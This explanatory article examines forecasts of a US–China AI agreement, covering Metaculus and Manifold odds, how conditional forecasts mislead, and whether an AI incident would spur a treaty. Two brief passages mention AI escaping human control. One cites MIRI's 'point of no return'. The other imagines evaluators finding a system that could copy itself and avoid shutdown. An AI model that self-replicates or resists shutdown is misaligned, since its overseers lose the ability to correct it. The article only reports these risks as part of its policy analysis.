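# When an international AI agreement might come: forecasts conditional on an AI catastrophe, a US–China thaw or short AI timelines

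## What is being forecast, and what odds are given without conditions?

An international AI agreement is an arrangement between governments about how they, and the companies on their territory, develop or use artificial intelligence (AI). Some supporters fear AI systems that escape human control, others fear misuse by terrorists or armies, and others fear a race in which each country skips precautions to stay ahead. The United States and China matter most because most of the companies building the most advanced systems are American or Chinese. The two governments have held official talks on AI since 2024 but have not agreed to limit its development.

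Fairly few people have published odds on whether countries will reach an international AI agreement. Those odds range from 5% to 35% for the years up to 2030, and much of the spread probably comes from wording rather than disagreement. "AI agreement" can mean a yearly meeting of diplomats or a ban, enforced by inspectors, on the largest training runs (the computing jobs that produce new AI models), which shouldn't be expected to have the same odds.

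### From a dialogue to a verified limit

Talking is the easiest thing for two governments to agree on. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a dialogue in which each side explains how it identifies, assesses and reduces particular risks, without negotiating or giving anything up. It would include regular updates and perhaps a promise to get in touch about urgent problems. An incident channel goes slightly further by giving each government a standing line to warn or question the other when an AI system causes trouble. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on both in September 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

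A political commitment is harder to get. It is a public promise with no legal force and no inspections. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Brookings judged that this declaration fell short of a formal agreement. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper from the US nuclear-weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, calls it an agreement and suggests using it as the basis for an official dialogue on military AI. The difference in wording matters more in forecasting than in a policy paper, because a forecasting question must be resolved yes or no, and the answer can depend on whether a declaration like this counts as an agreement.

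The hardest agreement to reach is a verified limit on development, where each side caps what its companies may build and lets the other check. The fullest such proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that studies the dangers of AI more capable than humans. Under the plan, the United States and China would lead a halt, with verified limits on AI training and on dangerous research, until somebody can build such systems safely. Existing AI applications would stay available.

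From here on, a *substantive agreement* means one that includes the United States and China and limits or monitors AI development. Dialogues, incident channels and statements of principle do not count.

Moving from talks to limits on AI is as much a political step as a technical one. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomes talks and crisis channels between Trump and Xi because they would not constrain American developers. It warns against any drift toward enforceable limits, noting that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the great powers' battleships, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 both began as talks. Someone who agrees could think a dialogue almost certain and still work to keep the odds of a limit near zero. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, written shortly before the September summit, Campbell (2026)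 considered a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw a possible opening for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

Other terms concern what might happen before an agreement. *Transformative AI* has effects comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution, and people with *short timelines* expect it within a few years. *Decisive capabilities* give their holder a lasting advantage over rivals, or let an AI system escape human control, so that a later agreement could no longer change the outcome. MIRI calls the loss-of-control case a "point of no return", after which humans can no longer correct an AI whose aims have gone wrong. It says it does not know when that point might come.

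A *thaw* is a sustained improvement in US–China relations, shown by regular summits, an easing of the trade conflict and working channels between officials. The September 2026 summit showed some of these signs, but one summit is not enough to establish a sustained improvement. *Xi leaves Washington with trade truce extended to January* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi left with the truce extended to 10 January and the first AI talks held, but without deals on Taiwan or Iran.

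### Who produces the numbers

Most of the published odds come from two websites, Metaculus and Manifold. On Metaculus, volunteers enter probabilities for dated questions, and the site scores them when the outcome is clear. Until then, it displays a community forecast, which is roughly the median of recent entries. Manifold is a prediction market in play money, where traders buy "yes" and "no" shares and the price serves as the probability. In a busy market, traders quickly correct a wrong price because they profit from doing so, but in a market with nine traders, the price may stay where the last trade left it.

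Expert workshops are rarer. The main one here is AI Pathways, which Metaculus ran in 2023 with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It brought together experienced forecasters and subject experts, gave them four possible states of the world in 2030 and asked for probabilities. The remaining numbers come from single authors. For example, *How long will reaching a risk awareness moment and CHARTS* tries to estimate whether the United States and its allies, and China, would become alarmed early enough for an agreement still to reduce the risk of extinction. CHARTS is a proposed agreement on AI training. A single author can explain the full reasoning behind an estimate, which a community median never does, but the estimate reflects only one person's judgment.

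Far more people on Metaculus forecast the arrival of general AI than a US–China AI treaty. In June 2026, about 1,900 people had a forecast for the date of the first general AI system, with a median of February 2033. The site's longest-running question about a US–China AI treaty had 22 forecasters in autumn 2025.

### The Metaculus treaty questions

That question, Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), opened on 12 March 2024 and comes closest to covering a substantive agreement as defined above. A treaty counts if it "controls or monitors" AI development, and forecasters give the probability of one by each of several years. Metaculus resolved the 2025 part as "no" on 1 January 2025, so "by 2030" means before 2030 begins.

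These forecasts are all *unconditional*, meaning they assume nothing about what else happens. In October 2024 the odds on Metaculus were 20% by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 37% by 2040, and they were the same in December. By July 2025 they had changed only slightly, to 19%, 30% and 40%. In late summer or autumn 2025, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, a collection of eleven related questions, gave odds of 16% by 2030 and 25% by 2035.

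The same collection includes a nearly identical Metaculus question, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, except that the two countries need only sign. Its odds in January 2025, from 19 forecasters, were far higher, at 35%, 59% and 71% for the same three years.

Metaculus displayed those figures in a column headed "Me", as if they were one user's own entries, but they were probably the forecast of a very small community. A month earlier it had displayed 35%, 58% and 70%, so the figures had shifted only slightly, as a small group's median would if one or two people revised their forecasts. By autumn 2025, with 26 forecasters, the odds had fallen to 26%, 40% and 50%, so the 71% figure is out of date.

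The forecast for signing should be somewhat higher than the forecast for joining, because governments sign treaties that they never join. The United States, for example, signed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 1998 but did not ratify it. But 71% for signing and 37% for joining would mean that, if a treaty is signed by 2040, there is nearly a 50% chance that at least one of the two countries will still be outside it. That seems high. A more likely explanation is that a different group of about twenty people answered each question, and groups that small differ by chance.

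### Newer and stricter questions

The 2026 questions had more forecasters and lower odds. In June 2026, 144 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 9% chance to the United States and China agreeing before 2029 to limit the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems at a given time). On a second Metaculus question, 110 forecasters gave a 5% chance to the two countries signing a treaty before 2030 that limits artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. The treaty question has lower odds even though it allows one more year, which makes sense if forecasters thought that requiring a treaty, and one that covers AGI, made the outcome less likely.

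This 5% is well below the 26% for signing a treaty that "controls or monitors" AI by the same date, surely in part because limiting AI goes further than monitoring it. But the forecasts were also made most of a year apart by crowds of very different sizes, and nothing published separates these causes. For a limit, the 2026 figures deserve more weight. For the wider category that includes monitoring, the only forecasts are the older ones, from a couple of dozen people.

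Forecasters give higher odds to events that are easier to bring about. In July 2026, 86 Metaculus forecasters gave a 35% chance to a new international organization focused on AI safety before 2029, with at least three members of the G7 group of rich democracies taking part. That is about four times the odds of a US–China limit with the same deadline, and neither the United States nor China has to join. The factors users had listed included possible American opposition, which would make the organization less likely, and AI disasters that force cooperation, which would make it more likely. Forecasters also give higher odds to a country acting alone, at least over a longer period. On Metaculus, 106 forecasters gave about a 40% chance to US restrictions on computing capacity before 2050.

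Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* stood at 23% in March 2026 for a moratorium before 2034, with only nine traders. To count, governments must halt the training of frontier systems above some threshold, or cap computing power or capability tightly enough to prevent AGI, and must back this with real enforcement such as chip controls, inspections or sanctions. China need not agree, because the market also resolves yes if a US-led coalition adopts the moratorium and commits to enforcing it against outsiders with sanctions and credible threats of escalation. The 23% therefore includes some scenarios in which relations with Beijing have become much worse, so it can't be used as the odds of a substantive agreement.

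The detailed terms of such bets can start from a casual suggestion. When a Manifold user proposed "some international slow down" as an outcome to bet on, an automated assistant turned it into an agreement, signed before 2027 by at least the United States and China, that restricts frontier AI research because of extinction risk. In May 2026, Manifold's *Will the US and China Release a Joint Statement* put the chance of a shared technical safety benchmark by the end of 2027 at 25%. The benchmark would have to be agreed in the official dialogue that began in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Nobody had traded in this market, so the 25% was only a starting price and isn't evidence of the odds for the middle of the ladder.

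The latest of all these figures date from July 2026, so none of them takes in the September summit.

### The chance per year

Odds with different deadlines are easier to compare as yearly chances. If the probability of still having no agreement falls from *A* to *B* over *n* years, the yearly chance of an agreement is 1 − (*B*/*A*)^(1/*n*). On the "party to" question in December 2024, the chance of no treaty was 80% at the start of 2030 and 70% at the start of 2035. The ratio is 0.875 and its fifth root is about 0.974, so the yearly chance of a treaty between those dates is 2.6%, given that none has come before. The table applies the same arithmetic to both treaty questions. The rates are illustrative, and no forecaster has endorsed them.

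| Wording and date of forecast | Odds by 2030, 2035, 2040 | Yearly chance until 2030 | 2030 to 2035 | 2035 to 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party to, December 2024 | 20%, 30%, 37% | 4.4% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| Party to, July 2025 | 19%, 30%, 40% | 4.6% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Party to, autumn 2025 | 16%, 25%, – | 4.0% | 2.2% | – |
| Signed by, January 2025 | 35%, 59%, 71% | 8.3% | 8.8% | 6.7% |
| Signed by, autumn 2025 | 26%, 40%, 50% | 6.8% | 4.1% | 3.6% |

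Most of the fall from 20% to 16% on the "party to" question comes from the passing of time, not growing pessimism. If the chance of a treaty had stayed at 4.4% a year, nine or ten months without one would have lowered the 2030 figure to about 17%. On the "signed by" question, the passing of time explains a drop from 35% to about 31%, but the odds fell to 26%, so either some forecasters became more pessimistic or more pessimistic ones joined.

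For the 2026 questions, the yearly chance is 3.7% for an agreement to limit frontier AI and 1.5% for an AGI-limiting treaty. For Manifold's moratorium it is 3.3%, more than twice the rate for the AGI treaty, even though governments would have to do more under a moratorium with inspections and sanctions than just sign a treaty. The coalition clause may explain part of this gap, and the rest may be because the market has only nine traders. Where the two sites conflict, Metaculus is the better guide because its questions have over a hundred forecasters.

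In most rows of the table, the yearly chance is highest before 2030. If it had stayed at the 4.4% of December 2024, the odds by 2040 would have been 49% instead of 37%. Perhaps forecasters expect AI to alarm governments most in the late 2020s, or expect that after some date AI will have changed the world too much for a treaty of this kind to make sense.

A simpler explanation could be that no particular years are special. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 45% chance that Washington and Beijing are willing to make a treaty under some achievable terms. If they are willing, a treaty has an 11% chance of arriving each year, and if they aren't, it never arrives. This gives a 20% chance of a treaty by 2030, 31% by 2035 and 37% by 2040, which almost exactly matches the community's curve. The yearly chance falls because each year without a treaty is further evidence that the governments are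 unwilling. If forecasters think this way, the 20% averages two cases, and a forecaster who learned whether the governments were willing would change the 2030 forecast to 44% if they were and to zero if they weren't.

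## What does a conditional forecast say, and how can it mislead?

A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of one event on the assumption that another happens. For example, a forecaster might put the probability of a treaty at 20%, but raise it to 44% on learning that both governments were willing. The notation P(agreement | incident) means "the probability of an agreement given an incident", where an *incident* here is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm.

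The separate odds of two events don't show how the events are connected. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) gives the example of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Two people could agree on the chance that Bing would reach 5% of the search market, and on the chance that Alphabet's value would fall below $1 trillion, but disagree about whether the two were related. Metaculus therefore asked for the odds of Alphabet's fall in each case, and the community gave 56% if Bing reached 5% and 44% if it didn't.

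### Combining the two branches

Suppose, purely as an invented example, that a serious AI incident by 2030 has a 40% chance. If it happens, a substantive agreement by 2030 has a 25% chance, and otherwise it has a 5% chance. Out of 1,000 possible futures, the numbers would be:

| | Agreement | No agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| No incident | 30 | 570 | 600 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

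An agreement therefore has a 13% chance overall. The general rule, the law of total probability, weights each branch by its likelihood:

P(agreement) = P(incident) × P(agreement | incident) + P(no incident) × P(agreement | no incident) = 0.40 × 0.25 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.13

The first column also gives the odds in the other direction. Of the 130 futures with an agreement, 100 have an incident, which is 77%. Bayes' rule gives the same result without the table:

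P(incident | agreement) = P(agreement | incident) × P(incident) / P(agreement) = 0.25 × 0.40 / 0.13 ≈ 0.77

In this example, only 25% of the futures with an incident have an agreement. Someone who hears that 77% of agreements come with an incident may confuse the two figures and conclude that an incident would probably bring an agreement.

### Why a likely condition can't raise the odds much

Futures with both an incident and an agreement can't outnumber futures with an agreement. So P(agreement and incident) is at most P(agreement), and dividing both by P(incident) gives a ceiling:

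P(agreement | incident) ≤ P(agreement) / P(incident)

In the example, the chance of an agreement given an incident can be at most 0.13 / 0.40, or 32.5%, and it reaches that ceiling only if every agreement comes with an incident. A forecaster who accepted the 13% and the 40% but gave a 50% chance of an agreement after an incident would be contradicting themselves, because 200 of 1,000 futures would then have both an incident and an agreement, while only 130 have an agreement at all. To keep the 50%, they would have to raise the overall chance of an agreement to at least 20% or lower the chance of an incident to 26% or less.

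Assuming a condition that has an 80% chance of coming true can raise the probability of an event by at most a quarter of its original value, so 13% could become 16% but not 30%. The limit exists because the unconditional forecast already mostly describes futures in which the condition comes true. For a condition with a 10% chance, the ceiling in this example is above 100%, so it rules nothing out. The definition of an incident therefore matters a lot, because a looser one makes an incident likelier and reduces the difference it can make to the forecast. This also limits how much the published treaty odds can depend on a disaster.

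### Finding the conditions that matter

People write most conditional questions because they think two events might be related. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more systematic method in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, who are generalists with outstanding forecasting records. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability a lot.

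The answers form a *conditional tree*. Each node is an event, and each link has a number showing how much more or less likely that event makes the next one. In the report's made-up medical example, knowing that a person is vaccinated halves the odds of infection, and then learning that they were exposed multiplies the odds by 3.5. The researchers turned the interviewees' events into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what they would believe about extinction if it did or didn't happen.

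The institute scores a question by its *value of information*, which is the average amount the answer would move a forecast, weighted by how likely each answer is. The simplest version measures this in percentage points. In the invented example, an incident has a 40% chance and moves the forecast up 12 points, from 13% to 25%. The absence of an incident has a 60% chance and moves it down 8 points, so the average movement is 9.6 points. A hypothetical catastrophe with a 2% chance might raise the forecast by 47 points, from 13% to 60%. The average movement would still be only about 1.9 points, because the catastrophe probably won't happen and its absence would barely change the forecast. An event can therefore have a low score even if it would change the forecast a lot.

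For its main results, the institute converted these scores into the percentage of uncertainty about extinction that an answer would remove on average. Answering the best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, would remove 6.3%. Another question was whether by 2030 AI systems would do something like freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year, and answering it would remove 3.6%. The figure was 0.13% for a popular question from an existing platform about restrictions on computing power. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

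Even the best question in the conditional-trees study left more than 90% of the uncertainty in place. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues found a similar result in an eight-week experiment at the same institute in 2023, with 11 people worried about AI risk and 11 skeptics. One of the best questions they found would narrow the 22.7-point gap between the two groups by only about 1.2 percentage points when it resolves in 2030. Both studies were small, and some forecasts in the conditional-trees study were made in a minute or less. The forecasts were also about extinction or similar catastrophes, not agreements, so the method carries over but the scores don't.

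It may be hard to pick the right condition in advance. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, asked language models to name the questions their forecasts would depend on. They compared those answers with the questions on which repeated forecasts of the same event differed, using 15 Metaculus events and 59 college basketball games. The two lists overlapped less than they would have by chance. For one game, a model named free throws as a possible deciding factor, but its forecasts disagreed about things like how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier game. The model had all the scouting reports behind those forecasts, so missing information doesn't explain the failure. The study didn't test people, but if they have the same weakness, the few conditions used in existing questions about AI agreements may not be the ones that matter most.

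### Correlation is not cause

In the invented example, an agreement is five times as likely with an incident as without one, but this doesn't show that incidents bring about agreements. In 2022 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight warned against this kind of inference in *Prediction market does not imply causation*. Suppose traders think emissions are more likely to rise if a climate treaty becomes law than if it doesn't. They may think the treaty is harmful, but they may also think that it does nothing and that rising emissions would frighten voters into demanding the treaty.

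A hidden third factor can have the same effect. In a 2022 market about the war in Ukraine, the chance of a nuclear launch was 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone and an implied 5.4% if it didn't. Dynomight thought the most likely explanation was that NATO and Russian planes might clash over Ukraine. But the declaration might also reveal that NATO's leaders were aggressive and would soon do other dangerous things.

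For AI, the third factor could be the speed of progress. Suppose there is a 50% chance that progress is fast. If it is, there is an 80% chance of an incident and, whether or not one happens, a 25% chance of an agreement. If progress is slow, there are no incidents and there is a 1% chance of an agreement. These assumptions give the same figures as the table: a 40% chance of an incident, a 25% chance of an agreement if there is one and a 5% chance if there isn't. But in this example incidents have no effect on agreements. They only indicate that progress is fast, which is what worries governments. A reader could not tell from the conditional forecasts alone whether this was the case or whether incidents caused the entire difference in the chance of an agreement.

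An agreement that works also prevents some incidents, so some futures have no incident because they have an agreement. This lowers P(agreement | incident) and could hide a real effect of incidents on governments.

None of this matters much for pure prediction, since 25% is the right forecast after an incident in the example, whatever the cause. It matters to people deciding what to do, such as an official considering whether publicizing near misses would make an agreement more likely. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes that high forecasts of AI disaster, conditional on a company's plans going ahead, should trigger regulation. Abaluck accepts that forecasts of how each possible rule would change the risk would be more relevant to decisions, but defends the conditional forecasts as a sign that some action is needed, even though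 they don't show which.

Dynomight's surest remedy is to choose at random whether the condition happens, as in a medical trial, but nobody can do that with AI disasters or US–China relations. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a 2025 essay also by Dynomight, criticizes futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's idea of using conditional markets to make decisions. It distinguishes P(A | B), the chance of A if one observes B, from P(A | do(B)), the chance of A if somebody makes B happen.

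The essay describes a thought experiment with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. Traders buy bets on heads, the coin with the higher price gets flipped, and everyone who bet on the other coin gets a refund. Coin A is the better choice, but traders will pay more for coin B because if it turns out to be the tails coin, its price will fall and they will get their money back.

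In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agreed that prices in such cases are badly biased, but argued that this happens only when new information comes out after traders set the price and before somebody makes the decision. Organizers can avoid this by letting insiders trade and by announcing the timing of a decision just before making it. That seems workable for a company board deciding whether to fire its chief executive, but much less so for a US–China thaw, which would come from many decisions over several years by leaders whose intentions outsiders can only guess. Hanson pointed out in 2013 that a decision can reveal what the people making it know. A thaw would show that Trump and Xi, or their successors, wanted to cooperate, which would raise the odds of an AI agreement even if the thaw itself did nothing to cause one.

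### Which event comes first

The answer to "If there is an incident by 2030, will there be an agreement by 2030?" is yes even if the two countries sign in 2027 and the incident happens in 2029, so a forecast on this question is not the probability that an agreement will follow an incident. In the invented example, 100 futures have both an incident and an agreement. If the agreement came first in 30 of them, only 70 of the 130 agreements would follow an incident, or 54% instead of 77%.

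A shared deadline also leaves too little time for some agreements. An incident in November 2029 would meet the condition, but governments would have only weeks to negotiate. The forecast therefore understates the chance of an agreement within, say, three years of an incident. A later deadline for the second event allows more time but doesn't ensure that the second event follows the first. When Metaculus introduced conditional pairs, one suggested question was whether the United States would go to war with China by 2035 if China's economy became the larger of the two by 2030. A war in 2027 would still count if China overtook the United States in 2029.

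A better question is whether the two countries will sign an agreement within 24 months of an incident, if one happens before 2028. For the chief executive, Dynomight similarly suggests betting on the share price in two years, conditional on a firing in the next month. This rules out a falling price as the cause of the firing, though a third factor could still cause both.

Abaluck would require every conditional forecast to specify the condition, the outcome and its severity, the deadline, the places covered and the causal role of the AI model. In one example, the condition is that OpenAI releases a future model before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The outcome is a biological incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029, with access to the model as a substantial contributing factor. A causal test for an agreement would be harder to write, because governments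 usually have several reasons for signing one and don't always give the real ones.

### The TikTok pair

Metaculus has published one conditional pair on a US–China AI treaty, and it shows several of these problems. The pair was part of the *Conditional Cup* (2023), a tournament of about 60 conditional questions that ran from October 2023 to December 2024. The condition was that the United States would ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, or force its sale before 2025. Eleven forecasters gave the treaty a 1% chance by the start of 2025 if this happened and 5% if it didn't. In April 2024 President Biden signed a law requiring TikTok's owner to sell the app or face a ban. No treaty followed, so Metaculus resolved the first branch as "no". It annulled the second.

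Taken at face value, the two forecasts imply that acting against TikTok cut the odds of a treaty by four-fifths. The forecasters may have expected a ban to sour relations, but they may equally have thought that a government willing to spare TikTok would also want deals with Beijing.

But the 5% may not reflect much thought. Metaculus scores only the branch whose condition comes true. On the separate Metaculus question about the condition, *Will the United States government either ban TikTok or force a sale*, the final forecast from 107 people was 99%. Anyone who agreed would have expected only about a 1% chance of being scored on the "if no" branch. An honest forecast was still the best one to enter, but forecasters had almost no incentive to work it out carefully.

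Under the Brier score, a common penalty based on the squared gap between forecast and outcome, entering 5% when the true chance is 1% raises the expected penalty by 0.0016. If the question has a 99% chance of annulment, that increase falls to 0.000016. Metaculus uses a different formula, but annulment reduces the expected penalty in the same proportion. Conditional markets also give traders little incentive to be accurate when the condition is unlikely, since they get their money back if it fails. Because Metaculus annulled the branch, nobody will learn whether 5% was too high.

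With 11 forecasters, the gap between 1% and 5% could also depend on one person's answer. The median of 11 forecasts is the sixth in order of size. If five people had entered 1% for the second branch and six had entered 5%, the median would be 5%. If one of those six had entered 1% instead, the median would be 1%, the same as for the first branch.

Even if both numbers were exactly right, the pair would have been nearly useless. With a 99% chance of a ban or forced sale, the overall chance of a treaty was 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 5%, or 1.04%. Learning that the ban or sale had happened would have lowered that chance by 0.04 percentage points. The average change, weighted by the probability of each outcome, was about 0.08 points, compared with 9.6 in the invented example.

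A condition with roughly even odds avoids most of this, because each branch then has a good chance of being scored. The AI catastrophe case has the opposite problem to the TikTok case. If forecasters think a catastrophe is very unlikely, the "if yes" branch will almost certainly be annulled, and that is the branch that would show what they expect governments to do after a catastrophe.

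## How much would a serious AI incident raise the odds of an agreement?

Nobody seems to have published the odds of a US–China AI treaty if a serious AI incident comes first. The closest forecast covers only US policy. At the AI Pathways workshop in spring 2023, participants gave a 30% chance that the United States would limit training compute (the amount of computation used to produce a model) by 2025 if a "moderate" AI catastrophe happened before then, "versus 10%".

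### The 2023 workshop

*AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) describes a two-day workshop with around 20 participants. The organizers first asked the experts what would push the world toward each of the four scenarios for 2030. They then wrote questions about policies relevant to the roughly twenty most important answers. Small teams, each with at least one professional forecaster, made the forecasts.

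Most of the questions were conditional. Some concerned the odds of a policy with and without an earlier event, such as a *warning shot*, which is an AI incident short of ruin that could alert governments to larger dangers. Others concerned how far a policy would reduce a later danger. On average only five or six people answered each question, so one participant's change of mind could move the published medians. Aldred told readers not to treat the forecasts as fully authoritative and said they had "low to moderate resilience", meaning that more information or thought might easily change them.

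The term "moderate catastrophe" could cover less severe events than it suggests. It meant any disaster, or series of disasters within 30 days, that led a senior official of a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. The official could be a head of state, a cabinet member or a national security adviser. A bad cyberattack might therefore count if one foreign minister publicly expressed concern about it. Participants gave a moderate catastrophe an 80% chance by 2030, compared with 2% for AI killing more than a tenth of the world's population.

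Aldred doesn't make clear whether the 10% is the chance of compute limits without a catastrophe or the overall chance, which includes futures with one. Suppose participants thought a moderate catastrophe before 2025 had a 20% chance. On the first reading, a catastrophe triples the chance of compute limits, from 10% to 30%, and the overall chance is 14%. On the second, futures with a catastrophe account for 6 of the 10 percentage points. The other 4 points come from the 80% of futures without one, so the chance without a catastrophe is 5%, and a catastrophe multiplies it by six. The first reading fits the workshop's design better, because many of its questions compared futures with and without a catastrophe.

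Some of the deadlines have now passed.

| Event | Forecast in 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US limits on training compute by 2025 | 30% after a moderate catastrophe, "versus 10%" | Did not happen |
| Required reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% | Arguably happened in 2023, then reversed |
| US limits on compute capacity by 2027 | 15% | None, with a few weeks left |
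| Moderate AI catastrophe by 2030 | 80% | Open |
| US–China treaty on transparency over large training runs by 2030 | 16% | Open, no treaty so far |

No AI disaster before 2025 clearly met the definition, so the 30% forecast was never properly tested. The absence of compute limits is consistent with a forecast of 10%, but it does little to distinguish that from a forecast of 2%.

The reporting question may be more informative. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make companies report their largest training runs, though no disaster had prompted the order. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Whether the order counts depends on the question's exact wording, but participants probably underestimated what general alarm about AI could achieve, at least for a while. Federal policy has since moved away from mandatory rules. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China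 Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, Trump signed an order in June 2026 for a scheme in which developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the federal approach as voluntary, focused on security and "adoption-first".

Unlike domestic limits on compute, a treaty needs agreement from at least two governments that don't trust each other. The workshop's 16% forecast for a transparency treaty was not conditional on a catastrophe, but combining it with the 80% forecast for a moderate catastrophe illustrates how much an incident could have mattered. The chance of a treaty given a moderate catastrophe could be at most 0.16 / 0.80, or 20%. If a catastrophe made a treaty three times as likely, the chance would be 18.5% with one and 6.2% without.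 On these figures, news of a moderate catastrophe should have raised the treaty forecast by at most four percentage points, because participants already expected one.

### Newer forecasts

A rarer and more harmful event could raise the odds of an agreement more. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports estimates from a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the conditional-trees study. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happens, has a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031.

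For the experts, that works out to roughly a 16% chance by 2031. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a US–China treaty limiting AGI a 5% chance of happening before 2030. If both figures are right, a major harm event could raise the odds of that treaty to at most 32%. The true figure is probably lower, but the survey doesn't show how much lower.

Without assuming an incident, the panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Like the workshop's compute limits, such a restriction would not require China's agreement.

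Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) covers a much worse disaster and closely resembles the most informative question from the conditional-trees study. Its 23 forecasters put the chance of an insufficient policy response at 75%, with the middle half of forecasts running from about 62% to 85%. By autumn 2025 there were 34 forecasters and the figure was 78%. This doesn't directly measure the chance of a treaty, since an insufficient response could still include a weak one and a sufficient response might not need one. But these forecasters don't expect a million deaths to be enough, by themselves, to make governments respond adequately.

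Manifold traders have bet on related questions. Mantic's *Conditional on the following events*, a version of the institute's questions, includes AI incidents among its conditions, but the outcome is human extinction rather than an international agreement.

Foreign-policy experts are more hopeful that an accident would improve AI governance. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports on a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, which received 362 responses between April and June 2026. More than 70% of respondents thought a serious AI accident would make AI governance more coherent by 2035, and only 9% expected it to have minimal effect. The baseline was low, with a median score of 29 out of 100 for how coherent governance would be.

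These percentages are shares of respondents and don't measure how likely each person thought an agreement would be. Someone who expected an accident to move the score from 29 to 32 could have given the same answer as someone who expected a treaty. CFR's summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, calls an accident the "most likely trigger for change", which goes further than the survey result because respondents judged only what an accident would do if it happened.

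### Why governments might respond, and why they might not

The workshop participants repeatedly said that an incident could help by winning support for existing proposals that are politically out of reach. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that governments are usually bad at acting on predictions. After an incident, supporters of regulation only need to ask governments to respond to a failure that has already happened, rather than to prevent a harm that nobody has seen.

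Some skeptics would probably change their minds too. In the 2023 experiment by Rosenberg and colleagues, participants who doubted AI would cause an existential catastrophe mostly found theoretical arguments unpersuasive. They would give more weight to real demonstrations, such as independent evaluators finding that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown.

An agreement between rivals also requires both sides to share the fear. If leaders in Washington and Beijing each believe that the next accident could be their own, both have a reason to accept limits in exchange for limits on the other. They would also need a way to check compliance. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that countries could verify many kinds of agreement even at short notice, given enough political will. Inspectors could immediately begin visiting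 data centers and counting chips. Less intrusive methods need years of research, so governments that put off this research until after an incident would have to choose between letting foreign inspectors in and trusting each other.

The best-known argument on the other side comes from Nate Soares of MIRI. In early 2021 he urged people in effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, to practice for AI by getting governments to act sensibly on biological risks. The obvious target was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them.

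*Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) argues that if governments couldn't coordinate on viruses after a pandemic, they wouldn't coordinate on AI after a warning shot. COVID-19 had just killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, yet the world was nowhere near a global ban on gain-of-function research, and the US government was still funding it. Soares thought a ban should have been fairly easy, because few researchers wanted to do this work and it often depended on public money. AI, by contrast, has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the case for expecting disaster is more abstract.

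Soares took fairly seriously the objection that the people giving good advice on pandemics in 2021 were young and little known, and that in twenty years they might be senior enough for governments to listen. But Soares doubted that even senior advisers make much difference, and thought that anyone counting on these people should explain why they would be so much more effective by 2041.

Several commenters replied that COVID is only one case. Governments acted strongly after the 11 September attacks and fixed the Y2K bug in their computers, and the United States paid to secure Soviet nuclear weapons after the Cold War. A government can also fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one, because different people and institutions handle them. One commenter who had worked on pandemic policy in Britain found that policy surprisingly easy to influence. Another pointed out that American campaigners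 normally allow six to ten years for a major reform, so the lack of results by 2022 proved little.

Rob Bensinger, Soares's colleague at MIRI, answered that past successes are too low a standard. As Bensinger describes the argument, controlling advanced AI is harder than anything governments have managed before, so they would have to do better than they ever have. COVID was a rare chance to see whether outside advisers could get governments to do that, and the advisers were unable to.

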